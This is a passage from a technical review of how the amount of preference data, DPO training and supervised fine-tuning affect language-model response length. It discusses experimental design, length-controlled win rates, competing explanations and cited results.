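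A better approach is to run the same small grid of settings at every dataset size and report length for all of them. *AdaDPO* (2026) compares its method with DPO on a grid of 16 combinations of learning rate and β. The method gave shorter answers than DPO in 12 of them, so a comparison at one randomly chosen setting would have had a one-in-four chance of missing the reduction.

### More prompts, more pairs or more samples

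Developers can enlarge a dataset by adding new prompts, making more pairs from each existing prompt, or sampling more candidate responses before choosing a pair. These methods may affect response length differently.

Preference datasets often have more pairs than prompts. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 36,299 usable comparisons but only 22,756 distinct prompts in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. The ratio is higher in Feng and Yang's set of 325 pairs, which has 65 prompts, each with one chosen response (the original sonnet) and five rejected responses from the model. This set has more rejected responses than their set of 65 pairs, but the same prompts and chosen responses.

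Pairs that share a chosen response also give less information about the length gap. If all the lengths are independent and equally variable, the gaps of two such pairs have a correlation of 0.5. With $m$ pairs per prompt, the variance of the mean gap is then larger than for the same number of independent pairs by a factor of

$$1 + 0.5\,(m-1)$$

With five pairs per prompt, the factor is 3, so 325 pairs estimate the mean gap only about as well as 108 independent ones.

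When a dataset has many pairs per prompt, a random sample of the pairs still includes nearly all the prompts. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, used DPO to train a model to resist misleading arguments and accept valid corrections. They made six pairs for each combination of question, persuasion technique and direction of persuasion. With six techniques and one direction, each question has 36 pairs, and a random 20% sample of all pairs has only about a 0.03% chance of including none of them. Varying the size of such a dataset by sampling pairs therefore mainly tests the effect of the number of pairs per question. To test the effect of the number of questions, researchers have to sample questions and keep or drop all of each question's pairs together. The metrics defined in the paper are accuracy and how often the model changes its answer, and do not include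 response length.

Sampling more candidates per prompt can change the length gap even if the number of pairs stays the same. In the earlier example, where length and reward had a correlation of 0.3 and length had a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the best of five candidates was on average 70 tokens longer than the worst. The gap grows to 112 tokens with 20 candidates and 150 with 100, because the highest and lowest rewards lie further apart in a larger sample and length is correlated with reward.

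*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that the most successful pairs usually had a chosen response about two standard deviations above the mean reward and a rejected one about two below. Pairing the best and worst candidates from a large sample was often less effective. In the same example, pairs chosen by the two-standard-deviation rule have an expected length gap of 120 tokens however many candidates there are, so a rule of this kind would also help in a length experiment.

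*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) enlarged a DPO dataset from 5,000 to 20,000 pairs by sampling more responses, and scores on SysBench, a test of instruction following, hardly changed. *HPS* (2025) reports training with 5, 20, 50 and 100 responses per prompt and finding stable scores for reward and for BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference text.

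| Source | What changes with size | Sizes | Outcome compared across sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernardelle and Demartini | Random share of a mixed pool | About 13,450 to 67,248 pairs | MT-Bench wins and ties |
| Feng and Yang | Prompts, or rejected responses per prompt | 65, 97 and 325 pairs | Character overlap with the original sonnet |
| *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* | Responses sampled to make pairs | 5,000, 15,000 and 20,000 pairs | Instruction-following scores |
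| *HPS* | Responses per prompt | 5, 20, 50 and 100 responses | BLEU and reward-based scores |

None of these outcomes measures response length. Bernardelle and Demartini's design comes closest to what a length study needs, and measuring the length of their 15 models' answers would have taken little extra work. But the paper doesn't give the number of epochs or steps. Training took about two hours on the smallest datasets and up to a day on the largest, so the models trained on more pairs presumably also trained for more steps.

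Feng and Yang's design is much less suitable. The model for the 97 pairs had trained on all 131 training sonnets during SFT, while the models for the 65 and 325 pairs had trained on only half of them. Sonnets also have a fixed number of lines, so their length can't vary much.

### What to record

Mean length is the natural measure to start with because it determines the cost of generating answers, but a few very long answers can change it a lot. Suppose a model answers each of 200 prompts in 200 tokens. After DPO, it repeats itself on ten of the prompts until it reaches the token limit, which raises the mean even though the other 190 answers stay the same length.

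| Cap | Mean length | Median length | Answers at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 216 | 200 | 5% |
| 2,048 tokens | 292 | 200 | 5% |
| 4,096 tokens | 395 | 200 | 5% |

The model behaves identically in all three rows, but its mean length has grown by 8, 46 or 97% depending on the cap. The mean would also be 292 tokens if every answer had become 46% longer, which would need a different remedy. The median distinguishes these two cases, so *InstructReplay* compares medians across its 60 fine-tuned checkpoints. However, the median would still be 200 if 40% of the answers doubled in length and the rest stayed at 200 tokens. Reporting the 10th, 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles as well would reveal such a change.

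The share of answers that reach the token cap shows how much the cap affects the results. Ahrabian et al. and Feng and Yang both stopped generation at 256 tokens. With a cap this low, mean length levels off once many answers reach it, so a plateau may only mean that the cap cut the answers off. Repetition needs a separate measure, such as the share of word sequences that have already occurred in the answer, because an answer that reaches the cap by repeating itself is a different failure from one that is still adding detail.

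Researchers should report KL divergence per token as well as per response, since the per-response total rises with length. In Ahrabian and colleagues' results, SimPO's best model had a total divergence 20.7% lower than DPO's, but its answers were also 22.9% shorter. Dividing the totals by the mean lengths gives about 0.47 per token for SimPO and 0.46 for DPO, so SimPO's lower total comes entirely from its shorter answers.

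### Length-controlled win rates

A length study also has to measure quality, to show whether the extra text was worth having. The regression in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, which corrects for the judge's liking for long answers, models the chance that the judge prefers a model's answer to the baseline's as

$$p(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(q + \phi \tanh(\Delta L / s) + d_x\big)$$

Here $q$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and $d_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences. The weight $\phi$ measures how strongly length influences the judge. To get the length-controlled win rate, we set $\Delta L$ to zero and average over the instructions.

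Suppose that $q$ and $d_x$ are zero and $\phi$ is 1. A model whose answers are always longer by $s$ wins 68% of comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate is 50%. The $\tanh$ function levels off for large differences, so answers longer by $2s$ win 72% and answers longer by $10s$ win 73%. An answer that reaches the cap therefore gets almost the same correction as a very long one.

The correction works well but not completely. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the baseline, for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. Its raw win rates were 22.9, 50.0 and 64.3%, while its length-controlled rates were 41.9, 50.0 and 51.6%. For Claude 2.1, the length-controlled rate still rose from 18.2% with concise answers to 30.3% with detailed ones. Some of the remaining difference may reflect answer quality, since a concise answer can leave out something useful.

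*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports a similar test on a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned to obey word limits. When only the limit in the prompt changed, the model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29%. In a study of dataset size, a difference of a few points between two models could therefore come from the length of their answers, even after the win rate is corrected for length.

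The length-controlled and raw win rates can also move in opposite directions. In the same paper, Llama 2 70B Chat's answers averaged 296 words before fine-tuning and 218 after SFT and DPO on 3,200 pairs. The raw win rate fell from 14.7% to 12.6%, while the length-controlled rate rose from 13.9% to 23.3%. SFT may have caused much of the shortening, so length growth under DPO should be measured from the SFT model. When answers grow, the raw rate can rise while the length-controlled rate falls. Geng and colleagues suspect that length control explains the low AlpacaEval 2 score of their model trained on GPT-4o's labels, because that model wrote longer answers.

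AlpacaEval fits $q$ and $\phi$ separately for each model, so adding a model doesn't change the others' scores. Arena-Hard-v2 instead fits the effects of all the models and of length together, according to *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026). On the benchmark's hard prompts, this length correction lowered one model's score from 20.40 to 17.30. Because of the joint fit, a model's corrected score can depend on which other models are in the comparison, so a size study should score all its models in one batch.

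A length-controlled win rate doesn't show how long the answers are. Two models can have the same rate even if one writes twice as much as the other, so when the rate stays flat across dataset sizes, length may still have risen or fallen. The rate also doesn't show changes in other traits. Lamparth and colleagues, who found that a length penalty made a model overconfident, recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the trained model's own answers.

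## Why length may rise and then fall as data is added

Adding preference pairs might at first lengthen a model's answers, because training lasts longer, and later shorten them, because the model learns from a larger dataset to recognise quality and not just length. A direct test would report mean response length at three or more dataset sizes, along with the seeds and training steps. A search of mostly research papers found no such experiment, but one may exist in theses or forum posts, which the search barely covered. The rise and fall is still a hypothesis, and the nearest evidence is benchmark scores at several dataset sizes and response lengths at a few points in one training run.

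### Scores at different dataset sizes

Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 models with DPO on different numbers of preference pairs, in which the chosen response came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. Scores on AlpacaEval and on the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell. Scores on the mathematics benchmark AIME 2024 kept rising beyond that range. Early experiments with pairs judged by GPT showed similar trends.

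These scores would be consistent with answers that kept getting longer throughout the sweep. Ettinger and colleagues note that AIME scores rise with response length, and their main results report AlpacaEval as a length-controlled win rate, which doesn't reward extra length. Steadily longer answers could therefore have raised the AIME score without raising the AlpacaEval score. But length could also have peaked at 100,000 pairs while the model kept improving at mathematics. More pairs also meant more training, so the sweep doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

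*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) tested JPO, a relative of DPO that can also use comparisons between responses to different prompts, on datasets of different sizes. On Reddit summaries, the win rate against the reference summaries rose from 42.4% with 100 comparisons to 71.7% with 9,000, but changed by less than 1% between 4,000 and 9,000. The length of the summaries may have levelled off at the same point, but we can't tell from the win rate.

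Tan and colleagues found that two effects of the same data can level off at different dataset sizes. They trained a model to resist misleading arguments, using between 20% and 100% of their pairs. As they added data, the rate at which the model gave up correct answers soon stopped falling, but the model kept becoming less willing to accept valid corrections, an unwanted side effect. If length behaves like this side effect, it will keep growing after the useful effects of training have levelled off.

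*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports response lengths over successive rounds of DPO. The starting model's AlpacaEval answers averaged 1,376 characters, and after one, two and three rounds they averaged 2,058, 1,938 and 2,045. The researchers introduced a length penalty in the second round, so the small dip in that round can't be attributed to more data.

### Response length during one run

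The closest evidence on length comes from Yamamoto and Kawahara. They first trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on text about the stories in QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They then trained it on 52,582 preference pairs meant to help it recall the stories without seeing them, mixed with general preference data. One pass took about 3,000 steps.

Because the learning rate was constant, with no warmup, a checkpoint halfway through the run should resemble a model trained on half the pairs. Yamamoto and Kawahara checked this by training a separate model on a quarter of the data. Its accuracy differed from the matching checkpoint's by 0.9 percentage points, about as much as two runs with identical settings differ. They did not compare the two models' response lengths.

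| Training | Mean words | Median words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28 | 11 | 56.2% |
| Style-debiased DPO, half the pairs | 200 | 140 | 59.2% |
| Style-debiased DPO, all the pairs | 382 | 150 | 58.0% |
| DPO, learning rate $5\times10^{-7}$, all the pairs | 15 | 5 | 54.6% |
| DPO, learning rate $10^{-6}$, all the pairs | 223 | 35 | 47.0% |

Style-debiased DPO, the paper's own method, reverses the preference on pairs whose rejected response was factually correct. It weights the reversed pairs so that differences in style, including length, cancel out at the start of training. Answers still grew longer. By halfway through training, the model had begun to recall parts of the story before choosing an answer, and its accuracy had improved.

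The growth in length in the second half came mostly from repetition. The mean length nearly doubled but the median barely changed, and the share of answers that reached the length limit rose from 2.8% to 14%. In these answers, the model typically gave its choice near the beginning and then repeated a sentence, in one case 23 times. If the answers that reached the limit averaged 1,700 words, the mean for the other answers rose only from about 157 to 167 words.

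This is the closest result to a curve of response length against dataset size, and length rises throughout. But it covers only two nonzero dataset sizes, comes from one seed, and uses reversed preferences, unlike ordinary DPO. The number of training steps also grew with the number of preference pairs.

The two DPO runs used the same pairs and the same number of steps but different learning rates. At the lower rate, answers became shorter, as expected, since the chosen response was the shorter one in at least 98% of the story pairs. At twice that rate, answers became far longer than before training, and only 64% were in a valid format, compared with 97%. Yamamoto and Kawahara treat the learning rate times the number of steps as a measure of total training. On that view, answers may first shorten and then lengthen as training continues, which is the opposite of a rise and fall. The runs also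 show that total training can change length by a factor of 15 at a fixed dataset size.

Over-training doesn't always make answers long. IPO, another preference loss, gave answers of 19 words at the end of its run, although only 55% of them were in a valid format. In a separate task about facts that change over time, DPO raised the Llama model's mean answer length from 6 words to 40 but cut Qwen3's from 7 to 3. The Llama model's median fell from 4 words to 3, so a few very long answers caused the increase in its mean.

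### What the explanations predict

Several explanations could account for a rise in response length, a fall or both. Their predictions depend on whether researchers train for one epoch at every dataset size or for the same number of steps.

| Explanation | Length as pairs are added, one epoch | Length as pairs are added, equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Too few steps at small $N$ | Rises | No change |
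| Length learned before subtler features | Rises, then may fall | No change until pairs repeat |
| More pairs separate quality from length | May fall once there are enough steps | Falls |
| Over-optimisation | Rises sharply at large $N$, or falls if answers break down | No change |
| Memorisation of repeated pairs | No effect | Rises or falls, then levels off |
| Changes in the data mix | Any shape | Any shape |
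| Chance variation | Peaks at different sizes in different runs | Peaks at different sizes in different runs |

Each row considers one explanation alone, with a constant learning rate. Several may operate at once.

### More steps, and length before quality

When every dataset gets one epoch, small datasets may provide too few training steps, which could explain why length rises as data is added but not why it later falls. Researchers could test this by training on 1,000 pairs for four epochs and on 4,000 pairs for one, so that both runs take the same number of steps. If the answers are equally long, and longer than after one epoch on 1,000 pairs, the extra steps are enough to explain the rise.

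Length may also be easier to learn than quality, as the simple-feature hypothesis holds. A small linear model, again only an illustration, shows how this could produce a fall as well as a rise. Suppose that a response's true score depends only on its quality, but that length and quality have a correlation of $\rho$. We standardise both and train a model to predict the score from them by gradient descent on half the mean squared error, starting with zero weight on each. After training time $t$, the weight on length is

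$$w_{\text{length}}(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{-(1-\rho)t} - e^{-(1+\rho)t}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the weight on length rises to a peak of 0.19 at $t = 1.1$, when the weight on quality is 0.62, and then returns to zero. Early in training, length is useful because longer responses are usually better. Once the model has learned to recognise quality, any weight on length makes its predictions worse, so training removes it. If quality were much harder to learn than length, the weight on length could get close to 0.5 before falling.

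A language model trained with DPO may not follow this pattern. In Park and colleagues' experiment, answers kept getting longer throughout two epochs. Either the model never learned quality well enough for the weight on length to fall, or something else kept lengthening the answers.

Researchers could test this explanation with a single long training run on a large dataset with no repeated pairs. At many points during the run, they would measure response length and how well the implicit reward predicts preferences on held-out pairs whose two responses are equally long, so that length can't help the prediction. If responses start to shorten as accuracy on these pairs improves, the model is probably replacing length with subtler features.

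### Telling quality from length

The linear model has unlimited data, but with few pairs, a model may be unable to tell whether annotators preferred the longer response or the better one. Suppose the longer response is also the better one in 80% of pairs. The shorter response is better in 20 pairs out of a set of 100, and in 2,000 out of a set of 10,000. Twenty examples on twenty topics may teach the model very little about what makes an answer better, so it relies on length. With 2,000, it can rely on length less, and its answers may become shorter.

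This explanation depends on how many distinct pairs the model sees, so it predicts that length growth will fall even when every run has the same number of steps. It doesn't predict a fall to zero, because if annotators really favour somewhat longer answers, more data should make the model's preference for length more accurate rather than remove it.

Tie training could test whether a small dataset leads the model to confuse length with quality. Moya and colleagues proposed the method, which Yamamoto and Kawahara describe. It adds pairs of equally good responses that differ only in features such as length, and labels them at random. These ties create no average preference for longer responses, but they teach the model that length alone doesn't decide which response wins. Researchers could train on 1,000 ordinary pairs with and without ties, keeping the number of updates on ordinary pairs the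 same. A third run would use 10,000 ordinary pairs for the same number of updates. If adding ties shortens responses about as much as adding 9,000 ordinary pairs, the small dataset probably led the model to confuse length with quality.

### Over-optimisation and repeated pairs

Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates rise and then fall as DPO continues. This over-optimisation is a decline in quality, and length need not fall with it. The runaway answers that Yamamoto and Kawahara reported became longer as they became worse. If over-optimisation usually takes this form, and training lasts one epoch on each dataset, length should grow steadily with more data or increase suddenly at the largest sizes.

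A good test is to train on the same 50,000 pairs each time and vary only the learning rate or the stopping point. If length changes as much as it does between dataset sizes, the amount of optimisation is enough to explain the difference. Researchers should also record repetition and the share of unusable answers, to help tell whether answers are shorter because the model has learned to be concise or because it has started to write fragments.

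When a small dataset is repeated over many training steps, the model can memorise its pairs. A memorised pair has a large margin $\Delta$, so it has little effect on later updates. At a margin of 5, its weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is 0.7%, compared with 50% at the start of training. Length would therefore stop growing early on small datasets and keep growing on larger ones, where the model still trains on pairs it hasn't fitted. For the same number of steps, length would rise with dataset size and level off once the dataset is large enough that no pairs repeat.

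Memorisation could also have the opposite effect, making answers longest with the smallest datasets and shorter as pairs are added. DPO constrains only the responses in the pairs, so a model trained on few pairs can fit them almost perfectly while moving probability to long, repetitive text that appears in none of them.

Researchers could test whether memorisation affects response length by training on 1,000 pairs for 1,000 steps and tracking length alongside the margins on training and held-out pairs. If the training margins keep growing while the held-out margins stall, the model is memorising. If length changes at the same point, but not in a run on fresh pairs, that would link the change to memorisation.

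The existing results on repetition measure scores, so they don't show whether repetition makes answers longer or shorter. In Feng and Yang's experiments, DPO on 65 pairs raised character overlap with the original sonnets by 0.28 points, but DPO on 325 pairs, which repeat 65 prompts, did not raise it. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024), which adds explanations of each preference to the training data, reports that extra epochs did not raise its model's win rate against a DPO model.

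### Changes in the data and chance

Developers rarely enlarge a dataset by drawing more pairs from exactly the same source. They may start with 2,000 carefully selected pairs whose chosen responses average 40 tokens longer than the rejected ones, then add 8,000 pairs from elsewhere whose chosen responses average 5 tokens shorter. The mean gap falls from +40 tokens to +4. Response length could then increase less because of the new source, although a graph would show only that the increase shrank as the dataset grew.

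Lu and colleagues showed that the mix of pairs can matter a lot even when the dataset size is fixed. Their DPO model trained only on pairs with a shorter chosen response scored far worse than the one trained on the same number of pairs with a longer chosen response. When they trained on the same shorter-chosen pairs with SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses, the average score was about 9 points higher and close to normal. The content of these pairs was therefore usable, and most of the damage came from how DPO handled their lengths. Geng and colleagues found that relabelling a fixed set of pairs with GPT-4o can also change response length.

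To test whether the mix of sources affects length, researchers can keep the number of preference pairs and training steps constant and swap one source for the other. They can also train on random subsets of the combined dataset, of increasing size. If length rises and then falls when the sources are added one after another, but not when the random subsets grow, the change in sources caused the pattern.

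Chance alone can produce a peak. Yamamoto and Kawahara trained their main model with three seeds. When they went from half the data to all of it, accuracy fell by 1.2 and 4.1 percentage points with two seeds and rose by 0.2 with the third. Had they used only the third seed, they would have seen no fall. Repeated runs at every dataset size would show whether a peak stays in the same place.

### An illustration with two opposing effects

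A rise and fall can result from two effects that would each change length in only one direction. In an invented example, length growth in tokens is

$$G(N) = \frac{200\,\big(1-e^{-N/1{,}000}\big)}{1+N/10{,}000}$$

The numerator represents the effect of more training steps, which adds at most 200 tokens and is nearly complete by 5,000 pairs. The denominator represents the effect of distinguishing quality from length, which halves the growth at 10,000 pairs and reduces it further as more pairs are added.

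| Pairs | Both effects | Without the denominator | Without the exponential term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | 19 | 198 |
| 1,000 | 115 | 126 | 182 |
| 3,000 | 146 | 190 | 154 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 50,000 | 33 | 200 | 33 |

With both effects, growth peaks at 147 tokens, at about 2,600 pairs. If we remove the denominator, growth rises to 200 tokens and stays there. If we remove the exponential term instead, growth falls from the beginning. Training every model for the same large number of steps would have roughly the same effect as removing the exponential term.

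The trend researchers observe also depends on which dataset sizes they test. Bernardelle and Demartini used between about 13,450 and 67,248 pairs. In this example, growth would fall from 85 tokens to 26 over that range, and the earlier rise would not be visible. Researchers who tested 100 and 1,000 pairs would see only the rise.

The numbers have no empirical basis, and the formula shows only that two effects can together make length rise and then fall. In the linear model above, a single training process was enough to make the weight on length do the same. Even a smooth curve of length against dataset size therefore can't show which explanation is right without the runs that distinguish between them.

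### The KL budget and the number of comparisons

A theory from September 2026 relates the amount of preference data to how far a model should move from its reference model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, consider a large set of possible responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability $p$. The model learns about rewards only from $M$ comparisons, and its average KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed $K$. The average gain in true reward, $\Delta_r$, then satisfies

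$$\Delta_r \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The bound combines a limit from the KL budget with a limit from the data. A model with a small KL budget can't concentrate its probability on the best responses, so its gain stays below $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ even with exact rewards. The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about the others, so the model can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$.

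Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable procedure comes within a constant factor of the bound. They conclude that the KL budget should grow in proportion to $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. With $p = 0.1$, a hundredfold increase in comparisons, from 1,000 to 100,000, only doubles $\log(pM)$, from 4.6 to 9.2. The budget therefore doubles too, and the maximum gain rises by about 41%.

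They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. They trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, used each to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses, and scored the picks with the large model. For the smallest reward models, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain across dataset sizes, and a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%.

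The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of comparisons. Each reward model had one pass through its data, with 600 comparisons per update, so the smallest dataset gave one update and the largest gave 500. The number of prompts also rose, from 2 to 1,000. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from longer training or more varied prompts.

The theory doesn't determine answer length, which could fall or rise as data is added. If a reward model trained on few comparisons overvalues length, a larger dataset could reduce this error and shorten answers at a fixed KL budget. But if developers follow the rule and raise the budget as they collect data, the fine-tuned model can change more, and its answers might get longer.

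The recommended budget would also do little to limit length. In the example above, the budget for 1,000 comparisons is a KL divergence of 4.6, which in the constant-stopping model is enough to make answers more than seven times as long. Aouad and colleagues couldn't have seen such growth in their experiments, because they selected from responses that the reference model had already written and never trained a language model on the rewards.

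To apply the theory to length, researchers would have to train language models on datasets of several sizes and compare checkpoints with the same KL divergence. They could then repeat the comparison using checkpoints whose divergence follows $\log(pM)$, with the same assumed $p$ throughout. If answers get shorter with more data in the first comparison but not the second, the larger KL budget is probably offsetting the benefit of the extra pairs.

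## How supervised fine-tuning differs

SFT trains a model to reproduce example responses, including where each one ends, so the examples set a target length. DPO trains on the difference between two responses, which can push length up or down but doesn't set a target. More data should therefore affect length differently under the two methods. Experiments that compare them at a fixed amount of data mostly fit this account.

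### A target and a direction

In the constant-stopping model, where $h$ is the chance of stopping at each token, examples with mean length $\bar L$ give an average SFT loss of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(h) = -(\bar L - 1)\log(1-h) - \log h$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $h = 1/\bar L$, so the loss is lowest when the model's mean response length, $1/h$, equals the mean length of the examples. The term $-\log h$ keeps the optimal length finite, because it grows without limit as $h$ approaches zero. This term cancels between the two responses in the DPO margin.

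The table compares the two losses for a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 200, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting mean of 200.

| Mean length of answers | SFT loss on the chosen response | DPO loss on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 6.80 | 0.693 |
| 300 tokens | 6.70 | 0.685 |
| 1,000 tokens | 7.21 | 0.673 |
| No limit | infinite | 0.668 |

If the 200-token response were the chosen one, SFT would train the model towards 200 tokens, while DPO would push it towards stopping after a single token.

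A real network adjusts its stopping point to the prompt, so its mean length on test prompts should match that of the training examples only if those prompts resemble the training prompts. The calculation also assumes that the software samples tokens with the model's probabilities. If the software always took the most probable token, a model with a 1-in-200 chance of stopping at every position would never stop.

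With more examples, SFT has a more precise target for mean response length. If example lengths have a standard deviation of 200 tokens, the standard error of their mean is 20 tokens for 100 examples and 2 tokens for 10,000. Two models trained on different random sets of 100 examples could easily differ by 30 tokens in mean response length, but with 10,000 examples each, the difference should be only a few tokens. More data should therefore stabilize response length rather than keep raising it.

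Under SFT, response length can still rise with dataset size if the examples are longer than the starting model's answers and every run lasts one epoch. A small dataset then gives too few training steps for the model to reach the length of the examples, and length levels off once the dataset is large enough. DPO sets no such target length, even when the preferred responses are exactly 20 tokens longer than the rejected ones.

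### One budget for examples and pairs

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) asked how developers should divide a fixed amount of data between SFT and preference training. They tried totals of 100 to 20,000 examples, counting a preference pair as one example. They used 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0% of each total for SFT and the rest for DPO. They mainly trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and tested them on summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics.

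Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best scores. With more examples, a higher share of preference pairs usually helped, as long as some SFT remained. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT worked about as well as training on 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

The result at small budgets may partly reflect how little DPO had changed the model. Each stage ran for two epochs at a batch size of 16, so 100 examples gave about 13 updates and 20,000 gave 2,500. DPO's learning rate was also a tenth of SFT's. The budget experiments therefore don't show whether small sets of pairs contain too little information or the model was trained too little on them.

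These comparisons measure scores, but an appendix gives mean response lengths for Llama 3 8B on 50 questions from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark:

| Training | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 289 |
| SFT on 1,000 examples | 426 |
| SFT on 1,000 examples, then DPO on 9,000 pairs | 446 |
| DPO on 10,000 pairs, no SFT | 568 |
| Responses in the training data | 457 |

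The base model often gave an answer with no working. SFT made its responses 48% longer, which brought them close to the length of the training data. DPO without SFT nearly doubled the length of the base model's responses, making them 24% longer than the training data. Raghavendra and colleagues describe many of these responses as rambling. In one example, about the price of a pair of boots, the model set up the problem and then wrote the same incorrect line five times.

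Two things could explain why DPO worked so differently after SFT. First, SFT trains the end token directly. Second, a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already had SFT on 1,000 mathematics examples wrote the responses in the DPO pairs, so they resembled the SFT model's answers much more than the base model's. DPO has little control over text unlike its training pairs, and the base model initially wrote mostly such text.

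With 50 questions, the small differences in the table are not reliable. If lengths have a standard deviation of 200 characters, each mean has a standard error of 28, so the 20 characters that DPO added after SFT could be noise. The gap of 122 characters between the two DPO models is less likely to be noise, though repetitive answers probably vary more in length. The comparison supports the view that SFT brings answers near the length of the data and that DPO without SFT can overshoot it. But it covers one task, has no repeated runs, and doesn't vary the number of pairs alone.

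### The Tülu 2 models before and after DPO

Answers that are longer after DPO may also be better. Hu and colleagues examined this using Tülu 2, a family of open models available both after SFT and after SFT followed by DPO. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval and on AdapAlpaca, their own version of it. For AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each prompt, one in each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference in the same range, so longer answers are judged against longer references.

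| Model size | Mean length, SFT | Mean length, DPO | AlpacaEval win rate, SFT → DPO | AdapAlpaca win rate, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 204 | 283 | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% |
| 13 billion | 193 | 277 | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% |
| 70 billion | 184 | 267 | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% |

The lengths appear to be in words. Lu and colleagues measured 262 and 382 tokens for the same pair of 13-billion-parameter models, which would be about 1.4 tokens per word.

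DPO lengthened answers by 39 to 45%, with no sign that larger models were less affected. The win rate rose on both benchmarks, but by 1.4 to 1.5 percentage points less on AdapAlpaca, where the reference answers are similar in length to the model's. This means 68 to 84% of the gain remained on AdapAlpaca. These shares depend on the scale, because an increase from 4% to 8% is a larger proportional change in the odds of winning than one from 8% to 12%. In log-odds, 53 to 67% remained.

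On either scale, at least half of the improvement doesn't seem to come from the judge's preference for length, but the exact share is uncertain. Each win rate is based on 805 prompts, with a standard error of about 1 point, so the difference between the two gains could be noise at any one size, though it has the same sign at all three. The judge may also compare a 390-word answer with a 210-word reference, which leaves some advantage for length. The comparison doesn't include a model that received more SFT instead of DPO, so some of the gain may come from further training of any kind.

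### SFT on long examples

SFT also lengthens answers when its examples are long. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) fine-tuned models on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses in Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. These models wrote longer answers than models trained on two other selections of data. When the researchers made the other models write answers of similar length, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 still preferred the model trained on the longest examples, so the selection had improved more than length.

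In one of these runs, answers became steadily shorter after an early stage of training, while the win rate kept rising. The stopping model doesn't explain this fall, because it predicts that answers steadily approach the examples' length. A network may learn to add detail before it learns to organise it and end the answer. Since length can fall during training without any preference pairs, a similar fall under DPO wouldn't show that the model had learned to tell quality from length. The run repeated the same 1,000 examples, so it shows an effect of training time, not dataset size.

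Choosing examples with long responses also changes the mix of prompts. *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that in about 70% of such examples, the main verb of the instruction was "write", "generate", "create" or "compose", so the model was trained on many requests for long pieces of writing and fewer simple questions. The trained model tended to write long answers. Its scores also rose on tasks that don't need long text, though GPT-4 was the judge and may have given longer answers higher scores.

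### Preference training that shortens answers

Training on preference pairs can make a model's answers shorter if the chosen responses are the shorter ones. Developers use this with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 solutions to each of 1,389 mathematics problems from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They kept the problems the model solved every time and marked the shortest solution to each as chosen and the longest as rejected, so the two differed mainly in length.

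They compared several training methods after 50 steps, or about 400 pairs. MATH-500 is the harder of the two benchmarks.

| Training | MATH-500, mean tokens | MATH-500, accuracy | GSM8K, mean tokens | GSM8K, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,223 | 92.2% | 1,677 | 91.8% |
| SFT | 3,844 | 91.0% | 805 | 89.4% |
| DPO | 2,823 | 92.0% | 1,059 | 92.8% |
| ORPO | 3,137 | 91.2% | 988 | 91.4% |

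DPO doesn't always lengthen answers. It shortened them by 33% on MATH-500 and 37% on GSM8K, with little change in accuracy. SFT shortened them by 9% on MATH-500 and 52% on GSM8K, so neither method is always better at shortening answers. The methods used different learning rates, so the loss may not be the only cause of the differences between them.

SFT doesn't need a loss near zero to reach the right length. In the stopping model, the loss is still 6.7 when the mean length matches a 300-token example exactly. Hong and colleagues argue that SFT can't enforce a preference for short answers, because its loss gets close to zero only if the model gives nearly every token of the chosen response a probability close to one. The stopping model and the large reduction on GSM8K both count against their argument.

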